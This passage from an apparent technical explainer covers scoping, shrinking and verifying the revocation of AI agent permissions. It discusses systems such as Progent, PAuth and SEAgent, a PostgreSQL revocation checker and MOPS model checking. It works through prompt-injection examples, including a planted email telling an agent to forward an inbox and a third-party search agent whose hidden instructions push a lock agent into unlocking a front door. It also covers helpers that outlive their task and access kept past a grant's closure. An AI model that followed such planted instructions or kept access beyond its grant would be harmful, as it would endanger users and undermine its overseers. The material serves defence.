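In the database job, the approval of change 12 serves that purpose. The main agent can choose when to send the request, but the content comes from the script the user approved. The risk moves to the approval itself, because the main agent wrote the script, perhaps after reading the planted instruction, and a user may not notice one harmful line among 200. Short scripts and a trial on a copy of the database make such a line easier to catch.

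A helper may also keep running after it should have finished, for example because it is waiting for another program to finish using the orders table, or because the main agent crashed before collecting the result. A frozen helper can't stop itself, so the runtime should start its own timer and stop the helper when time runs out. Before starting a replacement, the runtime should check whether the column already exists.

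### Predicting permissions from the task description

Someone has to decide which permissions each helper receives. A team can do this by hand for a few kinds of task, but a large company may have hundreds. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tests whether software can work out the permissions from the text of the task. The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

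- The department that assigned the task may use the permission at all.
- A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, predicts that the task needs it.
- No company rule forbids combining it with another permission in the set, such as reading the database and making web requests.

The main classifier is RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters. For each of 15 permissions, it outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the system grants the permission if the score passes a threshold. Riskier permissions have higher thresholds. In the standard setting, the thresholds are 0.7 for the riskiest group (which includes reading the database), 0.5 for the middle group and 0.3 for the safest.

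The dataset has 600 tasks that a language model generated for a fictional company with six departments. Each task is labeled with the fewest permissions it needs. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. For comparison, he tested a simple model based on word frequencies and Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose language model, with six examples in its prompt.

| Classifier | Tasks with an unneeded permission | Tasks without a needed permission |
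|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |

With 100 test tasks, each figure could be off by roughly 6 to 10 percentage points. Granting an unneeded permission increases what an attacker could do, while leaving out a needed one means the task fails or a person has to answer a question.

Noyan also gives each permission 1 to 3 points for risk. An agent with all 15 permissions has 31 points. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removes 27.9% of these points on average, and adding the classifier raises this to 84.4%. Removing permissions that the task needs also raises this percentage, so a system that granted no permissions would score 100%.

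Before the experiments, Noyan decided that the system would be fit for use in a real company only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a permission they needed and precision was at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. No setting met both conditions. The strictest setting reached a precision of 0.94 but left 27% of tasks without a permission they needed. Replacing the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list of allowed recipients gave the same precision and reduced the share of tasks missing a needed permission to 18%.

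Noyan blames much of the remaining error on permissions that are too broad. "Read the database" covers both harmless stock levels and customers' private details, and it accounts for 34% of the excess risk. Splitting it according to how sensitive the data is might help. Missing permissions are harder to fix because the omissions are spread almost evenly over 12 of the 15 permissions.

The company rules on combining permissions added nothing while the classifier was working. Without the classifier, the rules blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments. Nearly every blocked task needed only one permission from a forbidden pair, but its department was allowed both.

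The results also provide little evidence about attacks, because all 600 tasks are legitimate. Noyan treats the classifier as trusted, but warns that it will grant too much access if an attacker can influence the task description. Since the training and test tasks come from the same six departments, the classifier might do worse in a new department.

The system also predicts the permissions only once, before the task begins. If the database job arrives as a single task, even a perfect prediction would include write access, and the agent would have it for the full hour. Someone must still split the job into a schema change and a documentation task. Noyan suggests creating an agent for each task and shutting it down when the task ends. After the split, this would remove write access at minute 4.

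### Limits that shrink during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a check between the agent and its tools. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy listing the permitted tools and arguments. Progent blocks every call that the policy doesn't cover, and it adjusts these limits while the agent works.

In the paper's main example, the user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The policy at first permits only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be sent over Slack, a workplace chat service. The language model therefore proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack, which requires approval because it adds permissions. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the model proposes limiting posts to that account. Progent applies this change immediately because it only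 removes permissions. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger and the agent tries to follow it, the call fails because the policy has no rule for sending email.

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect without approval only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. An update that removes ten permissions and adds one therefore needs approval. To compare the policies, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a set of logical conditions has a solution. Here, a solution would be a call that *P*′ allows and *P* doesn't. The language model that proposes an update has no part in this comparison, so an attacker who misleads the model can't add a permission unnoticed.

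On AgentDojo, the set of simulated attacks mentioned earlier, Progent had these results:

| Setting | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| No protection | 39.9% |
| First policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The agents completed about as many tasks as before, and only 6% of the updates needed approval. On a second benchmark, the rate of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

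*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that text planted in a tool's output could lead an update to loosen those policies. Requiring a person to approve every expansion of permissions answers the second objection, provided that person reads the request. Shi and colleagues concede that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as planted text that makes the agent prefer one seller's product.

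For the database job, Progent could remove write access at minute 4 without anyone's approval, but the language model would have to propose the removal. The published tests measure attacks and completed tasks, not how often the model removes a permission after its last use.

### Services that check each call against the task

Progent protects only the tools behind its own check. PAuth, the system from *Beyond OAuth* that treats the user's task as the authorization, has each service check the agent's calls itself. Suppose the user writes: "If my Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." PAuth then works like this:

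1. The user signs the text, and both banks receive it.
2. A language model at Chase translates the task into a short program. Other software extracts from it the one call Chase should expect, which is a payment to Citi of a quarter of the balance if the balance is over $1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with its signature and a record of how it obtained the figure.
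4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300. Chase checks Citi's signature, calculates a quarter of $1,200 and accepts the payment.

If the agent asks Chase to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user first. An ordinary $500 spending limit would allow both payments.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 unauthorized calls, which changed an amount or recipient, used the wrong tool or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. It let all 100 tasks run without a question after the researchers rewrote unclear descriptions to include every detail. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without a question and the other 29 led to a question. An instruction such as "add her to the necessary channels" doesn't specify which channels, so the service can't check whether the agent has picked the right ones.

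Every unauthorized call in the test was designed to depart from the task. The result therefore shows that PAuth can compare a call with a clear task, but not that people usually write clear tasks. Each service also needs a language model and must see the user's request. The model cost 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, and each service pays this separately.

PAuth suits a schema change, where the user can name the table, the column and its type in advance, but not a bug fix, where the agent must read the code to learn what to edit. It also leaves each service to prevent an agent from repeating an authorized call in another session, so the database would have to record that the agent had already made the change.

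### Mandatory rules for several agents

Even a narrow permission can do harm when one agent gets another to use it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a home with several AI agents. The user installs a third-party web search agent, whose hidden instructions tell it to have the front door unlocked before each search. The search agent can't unlock the door itself, so it messages the agent that controls the lock. That agent is a confused deputy because it has the permission and uses it on the search agent's behalf.

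The researchers' system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, which sets rules that apply to every agent and that no agent can waive. Someone first labels each tool by its sensitivity and each agent and data source by its trustworthiness. SEAgent then records how information moves from the user through the agents to the tools. One rule blocks any tool of more than low sensitivity if an unverified agent appears anywhere on the path to it. In the example, the path runs from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool, so SEAgent refuses the call.

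No attack in the AgentDojo or InjecAgent benchmarks succeeded against SEAgent. Without protection, 39.1% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. But Ji and colleagues wrote the rules for these types of attack, and the front door example is a single case study. In their larger multi-agent tests, they turned the rules off and measured only speed and completed tasks.

SEAgent's rules can also block legitimate work. One rule stops an agent from making sensitive changes after it has read unverified outside text. If the agent learned from a customer's bug report which column to add, SEAgent would block the schema change unless someone had labelled the bug reports as trusted. Other rules can ask the user instead of refusing. The user can answer "Always allow this pattern", which saves a permanent exception, so SEAgent can accumulate old approvals just as coding agents do.

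### What separation costs, and when to use it

Ji and colleagues also measured the effect of separating every tool. IsolateGPT, an earlier system, puts each tool in its own compartment with its own language model, while a central model plans the work. The table shows how often the agents made the correct tool calls and how long a task took.

| Tools needed | No protection | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
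|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% correct, 11 s | 54% correct, 22 s | 75% correct, 9 s |
| Two | 79% correct, 10 s | 37% correct, 34 s | 71% correct, 11 s |
| Three or more | 63% correct, 16 s | 37% correct, 64 s | 68% correct, 13 s |

IsolateGPT also misclassified 18% of the legitimate two-tool tasks as attacks. These figures come from the makers of a competing system, but the pattern is plausible because each handover between compartments can lose information. The schema change needs only one handover, in which a finished script goes in and a short result comes out.

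Separation is therefore a good choice for steps that can be fully described in advance, such as a schema change, a payment or the release of a tested program. Temporary grants during the task, like PORTICO's, are better when the agent discovers what access it needs as it works. An agent fixing a bug may find partway through that it needs another file, then switch repeatedly between that file and the tests. Giving the file to a helper would mean explaining the whole problem to it and passing every attempt back and forth.

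The table compares the costs. The figures come from different tasks and models, so they can't rank the designs.

| Design | Failed or incomplete work | Questions for the user | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate helper | Stops if the step doesn't go as described | One per approved change | A helper and a separate account for each kind of step |
| PORTICO | Completed 87% of coding tasks, against 97% with a fixed list of permissions | A closed grant may need a person to reopen it | A contract for each task |
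| Noyan's classifier | 21% of tasks lacked a permission | Possibly one for each such task | Labelled tasks and more precise permissions |
| Progent | Little change | 6% of policy updates | A check between the agent and its tools |
| PAuth | None on fully specified tasks | 29 of 100 tasks in their original wording | Changes to every service, or a trusted go-between |
| SEAgent | Small changes in both directions | Only where a rule asks | Labels for every tool, agent and data source |

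Narrow limits also tend to bring back permission requests that saved approvals had removed, as with the task-limited approvals in the study of eight coding agents. A company that changes its database once a week will hardly notice one more request, but a separately approved helper would be a poor fit for commands that an agent runs all day.

A team can use both designs in one job. The main agent could edit the documentation under temporary grants and leave the column change to the helper. If the column later needs a correction, the main agent writes a second script, and the runtime starts a new helper once the user has approved the script as change 13.

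## Testing that the permission is gone

The helper for the schema change returns "applied" and exits at minute 4, and the runtime then revokes the helper's credential. Either the exit or the revocation can fail without anyone noticing. At minute 5, a separate program, the checker, should therefore test whether a write to the orders table would still succeed, rather than rely on the agent's account.

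### A check in five steps

Suppose the agent logs in to PostgreSQL with a token for an account called `agent`. To let it change the orders table, the runtime makes this account a member of `orders_owner`, the role that owns the table. At minute 4, the runtime should end the membership and have the token canceled.

Before the grant, the checker records what the agent can already do: the account's permissions and memberships, its open connections, stored approvals, tools, and any helpers or scheduled jobs. Comparing this list with the same list at minute 5 shows what the subtask left behind. But the comparison will miss any excess access the account already had at minute 0, because that access will be in both lists.

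After the closing event, the checker reads the permissions from the system that enforces them, here the database, because the runtime's records show only what the runtime tried to do. In PostgreSQL, functions such as `has_table_privilege` report whether an account has a certain kind of access to a table.

The checker needs to check the account's total access, because removing one source of a permission may leave another. According to PostgreSQL's *REVOKE*, a user who loses the right to read a table may still be able to read it through another role, through PUBLIC (the group that includes every account), or because other users granted the same right separately. Reading the permissions back shows any that remain, but only among those the checker asks about. `has_table_privilege` covers changes to a table's rows but not to its structure, so the checker must also ask whether `agent` is still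 a member of `orders_owner`.

The checker then **attempts an action that should fail**, as OpenSSH does when it tries to regain root. The action must be harmless in case it succeeds. For the orders table, this command would do:

`UPDATE orders SET delivery_note = delivery_note WHERE false`

The checker can use the account to run an UPDATE statement with a condition that is never true. No row changes, but PostgreSQL still checks whether the account may update the table. To test whether the account can still change the table's structure, the checker can try to add a column to an empty table that the company keeps for this purpose, with the same owner as the real one.

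The checker should also run both commands at minute 3, while the grant is open, and confirm that they succeed. Otherwise, a failure at minute 5 could be due to a typing error rather than the removal of the permission. A valid attempt can reveal access that the lists missed, but it tests only one action by one account at one moment.

Next, the checker **confirms that an allowed action still works**. The agent should be able to save a documentation file, and the company's web application should be able to read the orders table. If these actions also fail, the database may be down or the runtime may have removed too many permissions. This step doesn't detect extra access.

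Finally, the checker **compares the log of grants with the log of closures**. Suppose grant 41 opened at minute 0 and closed at minute 4, but grant 42, given to a helper at minute 2, has no closure. Grant 42 may still be active. The logs can also show that a grant was closed too late, or that a write succeeded after the grant was closed. They cover services nobody thought to test, but not access gained without a logged grant, such as through a password the agent found in a file.

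### Testing all five places

The permission can survive in any of the five places described at the start, so each needs its own test at minute 5:

| Place | What to read | What should fail | What should still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The database's list of open connections | The harmless update, over a connection left from the schema change | Saving a documentation file |
| Stored approval | The runtime's approval files | Running `psql --version` without a question to the user | Running `npm test` under its own approval |
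| Credential | The account's rights and memberships in the database | A new login with the token that worked at minute 3 | The web application's login |
| Tool list | The next prompt that the runtime sends to the model | A call to the removed tool by its old name | A call to the file-editing tool |
| Helper | The lists of running helpers and scheduled jobs | The harmless update, sent by the helper | The helper's work on the documentation |

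The checker needs a copy of the token for the credential test. It must protect this copy as carefully as the runtime protects its own, and delete it afterwards.

If the schema change ran under a more powerful Unix account, the process test should also confirm that the process's real, effective and saved user IDs no longer include that account's ID. Chen and colleagues require this for a permanent drop of privileges.

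The approval test needs a comparison with a fresh installation. If the fresh copy also runs `psql --version` without asking, the product never asks about that command and the test shows nothing about stored approvals. *When Consent Outlives Context* applies a strict version of this rule in its attack tests. It attributes an action to an old approval only if the same action led to a question in a fresh state, ran without one in the used state, and could be traced through the responsible rule to an approval the researchers had recorded.

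### The tool is gone but the token works

Suppose the runtime's closing code first removes the database tool from the model's list and writes "grant 41 closed" in the log. It then sends a request to the database to end the membership and another to the login service to cancel the token. Both requests time out, and the code ignores the errors.

At minute 5, the next prompt contains no database tool. If someone asks the agent to change the orders table, it truthfully answers that it has no tool for this. The runtime rejects a call to the old tool, and the two logs match. A company that ran only these checks would conclude that the permission had ended.

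But the database still lists `agent` as a member of `orders_owner`. When the checker logs in with the token from minute 3, the harmless update succeeds, so the agent could still change the table through its shell tool. To avoid the false entry, the runtime should write "closed" only after the database confirms the change.

*When Consent Outlives Context* mentions a related case in Muse, Meta's assistant. Abilities that users had delegated to Muse remained accessible through its account token, and an attacker on the same machine could use them later.

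### Refusals that prove nothing

The harmless update can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's permissions, so the checker has to look at the error code:

| PostgreSQL code | Meaning | What the checker learns |
|---|---|---|
| 42501 | Insufficient privilege | The account lacks a right that the command needs |
| 08006 | Connection failure | Nothing, because the connection broke |
| 25006 | Read-only transaction | The session can't write at present, but the account may still have the right |
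| 28P01 | Invalid password | The login failed, so the checker never tried the update |

Of these, only 42501 counts as a pass for the update. Even then, the checker should read the full message, because the missing right might be on something other than the table, such as the schema (the part of the database that contains the table). If the connection fails, the checker should try again. Code 25006 is easy to mistake for a pass because the update did fail, but the agent may be able to switch its session back to read-write mode.

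After the company changes the password, a new login with the old one should fail with code 28P01. A mistyped password gives the same code, so the checker must use the exact password that worked at minute 3.

The checker may also be using **the wrong identity**. If a tester runs the update from a personal account with no write access, the database rejects it even if the agent's account can still write. PostgreSQL distinguishes `session_user`, the account that opened the connection, from `current_user`, the account whose permissions apply. The checker should print both before each attempt and compare them with the values from minute 3.

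Some cloud services let a program ask which permissions it has, but the answer can mislead in similar ways. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for its notebook service, describes a query that returns the caller's permissions, so an administrator who runs it sees only their own. If the named resource doesn't exist, the query returns an empty list instead of an error, so a misspelled name looks like a successful revocation. Google Cloud adds that the query isn't meant for authorization checks and may "fail open" without warning.

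Cached permission data can make the result differ between sessions. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, sometimes caches this data to save time. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Azure RBAC* advises users who don't yet see a change to sign out and in again, which refreshes the data. A checker that signs in at minute 5 may therefore be refused while the agent's older session still has access. The checker should test the agent's existing session as well as a new one.

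Caching can also make a removed permission look as if it is still there. After an administrator removes a role with Azure's PowerShell commands, the command that lists an account's roles may still show it for about 10 minutes because the list comes from a cache. Microsoft suggests listing all roles for the subscription instead and filtering the result for that account.

### Waiting for a revocation to spread

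Large cloud systems store permissions on many servers, and a change takes time to reach all of them. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* confirms that an account may still be able to use a role after someone has revoked it. The official figures for Google Cloud and Azure are:

| System | Change | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Editing an access policy | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer |
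| Google Cloud | Changing who belongs to a group | Typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer |
| Azure | Removing a role | Up to 10 minutes |
| Azure | Changing the groups or roles of a managed identity, an account that Azure runs for a program | Several hours, because of a cache that lasts about 24 hours |

AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* gives no figure for how long a change takes to spread, but attributes delays to caching and to the time data takes to travel between servers and regions. AWS tells customers to verify that a change has spread before production work depends on it.

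If the agent's write access came from a Google Cloud policy, removing it at minute 4 would typically take effect at minute 6, but could take until minute 11 or later. Group membership is a poor way to grant access for a 4-minute task because, according to Google Cloud, removing an account from a group generally takes effect more slowly than adding one. The agent could therefore still have access for some time after it is removed from the group.

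These delays can also produce a misleading pass. A new permission takes time to spread too, so a server that refuses the update at minute 5 may never have received the grant. Because a single refusal is not enough, the checker should repeat the attempt for longer than the usual delay, through the same route the agent used for its successful write. It should also record the last success and the first refusal, because the time from the closing event to the last success is how long the access is known to have lasted.

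### Searching the code before deployment

The check at minute 5 covers only one run. Before anyone uses the software, its developers can search the code for any path on which it would keep a permission too long. *Model Checking One Million Lines of C Code*, by Chen, Dean and Wagner, describes using a tool called MOPS to find setuid Unix programs that run another program before dropping their privileges.

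MOPS uses model checking, an automatic search through everything that a model of a program can do. Chen and Wagner's *MOPS* represents the safety rule as a finite-state machine, like the one for user IDs described earlier, and the program as a pushdown automaton, which is a state machine with a stack. The stack records which function called which, so the search returns to the right place when a function ends. MOPS then looks for a path through the program that leads to the rule's error state.

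The rule for dropping privileges combines two small state machines. One tracks which of the program's three user IDs are root, and the other tracks whether the program has called a function that runs another program. A program breaks the rule if it makes such a call while any of the three IDs is still root.

Chen and colleagues explain the method with a short program that starts with root privileges:

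1. The program looks up the name of the user who started it.
2. If it finds the name, it writes a log entry and calls `setuid(getuid())` to drop root.
3. It starts a shell, whether or not it found the name.

If the lookup fails, the program skips the second step and gives the user a root shell. An ordinary test would probably miss this because the lookup nearly always succeeds. MOPS finds the bug because it ignores most data values and treats both branches as possible.

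#### What MOPS found

The researchers used MOPS to check eight software packages, with more than a million lines of code in all, against five security rules, and found more than a dozen new weaknesses. For the rule about dropping privileges, they checked 17 programs in about four and a half minutes of computing time. MOPS gave 20 warnings, and the researchers judged three to be real errors after reading the code.

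One was in OpenSSH's `ssh` program, which may run a separate program to ask the user for a passphrase. Before doing so, it called `seteuid(getuid())` and then `setuid(getuid())`. As described earlier, this sequence drops root permanently on BSD systems but leaves it in the saved user ID on Linux. The developers had apparently added the first call as a precaution, but the second alone would have worked on both systems.

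The program that asked for the passphrase couldn't use the leftover ID, because the kernel replaces the saved ID when a process starts another program. But an attacker who took over `ssh` itself after the failed drop could have regained root.

The second error was the same pair of calls in `ssh-keysign`, which signs data with the machine's secret key. The calls were supposed to drop root before the program ran complicated cryptographic code, but on Linux they left root in the saved ID while that code ran.

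The third warning led to `suexec`, which the Apache web server can use to run a program under the account of the program's owner. The researchers then found by hand that a local attacker could use `suexec` to run some of another user's programs with arguments the attacker chose.

The other 17 warnings were false alarms. Some false alarms come from paths that the program can't take. Others occur because MOPS can't determine whether the program being started is trustworthy, so it flags every call a privileged process makes to start another program. Three undergraduates and a graduate student who hadn't developed MOPS repeated the experiments in a few weeks of spare time.

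Schwarz, Chen and colleagues (2005), in *Model Checking An Entire Linux Distribution for Security Violations*, extended the search to 839 packages with 60 million lines of code. They reported 108 exploitable bugs, which may not all have concerned dropped privileges.

A program can still be faulty when MOPS gives no warnings, because MOPS assumes that the program has only one thread and no memory errors such as buffer overruns. The version used in the million-line study also didn't follow calls through function pointers, signal handlers or libraries loaded while the program runs.

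### Which parts of an agent system this can cover

Developers can apply the same kind of search to the ordinary code around the model, including the runtime, the reference monitor, the helper that applies a script and the service that issues credentials. For the database job, the rule could be that once the schema change passes its test, the runtime must close the grant before it sends the model another prompt. A search might find that the runtime notifies the user before closing the grant, and skips closing it if the notification fails.

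MOPS wouldn't suit most of this code, because it analyzes C code and can't handle programs that do several things at once. A runtime often waits for the model, a tool and the user at the same time. The developers would need a checker designed for such programs and would have to describe the outside services to it, including how those services can fail.

The model's choices can't be checked the same way, because its code contains no branch for "release the permission". Whether it outputs a release request depends on billions of numerical weights and all the text it has read so far, and nobody can list the paths from a passed test to that request.

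A checker can get around this by treating every model output as possible, much as MOPS treats both branches of a program as possible. It may then be able to show that the runtime closes the grant whatever the model does. Santos-Grueiro takes this approach with PORTICO, which treats the model's outputs as untrusted requests. But if the design relies on the model to release its access, the checker will always find a path on which the model never does. The checker can't measure how often that happens, so researchers have to run the agent and count the failures.

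### What repeated trials establish

Suppose a team runs the complete job 10 times and the checker finds no leftover permission. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If each run has a probability *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

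With a failure rate above this bound, a clean series would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

PORTICO's ten refusals in ten late attempts would therefore be consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, even if the attempts had been independent. A bound of 1% may not be low enough either, because a company that runs 200 such jobs a day could still have two leftover permissions daily.

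The formula also assumes that the checker detects every failure. The team can test this by leaving the permission active in some extra runs. If the checker detects only half of these cases, the bound doubles, from 1% to 2% for 300 clean trials.

#### Why repeating one scenario isn't enough

Suppose the runtime always revokes the main agent's access but doesn't revoke the copy given to a helper, and that agents start a helper in one job out of five. The true failure rate is then 20%. If the team tests with 300 runs of a job that doesn't use a helper, it will see no failures and may conclude that the rate is below 1%.

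Repeated runs can show how reliably an agent handles one scenario, provided the model's output varies. If the model gives the same output every time and nothing else changes, 300 runs contain no more information than one. To make a claim about the company's jobs in general, the team needs to test different jobs, drawn at random from those the agent will actually do. With 30 jobs and 10 runs of each, the safe number to use in the formula is 30, which gives a bound of 9.5%.

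Some failures are too rare to turn up in a random sample, so the team should also cause them on purpose, in a test copy of the system:

- Stop the runtime just after the schema change passes its test.
- Cut the network connection while the runtime is revoking the token.
- Start a helper just before the grant closes.
- Restore the agent from a checkpoint saved while the grant was open.

These tests show whether the system can handle particular faults. They shouldn't count towards the 300 trials, because the team chose them for their difficulty. A new model or runtime version may behave differently, so earlier trials are weak evidence about it and the team has to restart the count.

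### When a check fails

If the harmless update succeeds at minute 5, and any normal delay has passed, someone or something has to act at once:

1. **Stop the agent.** The runtime should refuse all further tool calls, including those from helpers. Asking the agent to release the permission and carry on would mean relying on it again.
2. **Revoke the access centrally.** The database administrator ends the membership in `orders_owner` or disables the `agent` account.
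3. **Replace the credential.** The administrator makes the database reject the old token or password, then closes any connections that are still open.
4. **Read the logs from minute 4 onwards.** They may show whether anyone used the leftover access. If someone did, the company may have to repair data as well as permissions.
5. **Repeat the whole check.** The agent should resume only when every place passes.

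In a cloud system, revocation can be delayed, as described above. Hacking the Cloud, a reference site on attacks against cloud services, therefore recommends first denying the account's actions with a policy for the whole AWS organisation. This policy may also take a few minutes to work, so the checker should keep testing until requests are consistently refused.

If the result is inconclusive, for example because the connection broke, the checker should try again while the agent waits. If it still has no clear answer after a set time, the runtime should treat the check as failed. If the forbidden update fails as it should but the agent can no longer save its documentation, the runtime has removed too much access. This is less urgent, and the runtime can restore access to the project's files without reopening the database grant.

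The developers should add each real failure to their set of test scenarios. After fixing the cause, they need to run a new series of trials, because the earlier clean runs came from a system that contained the fault.
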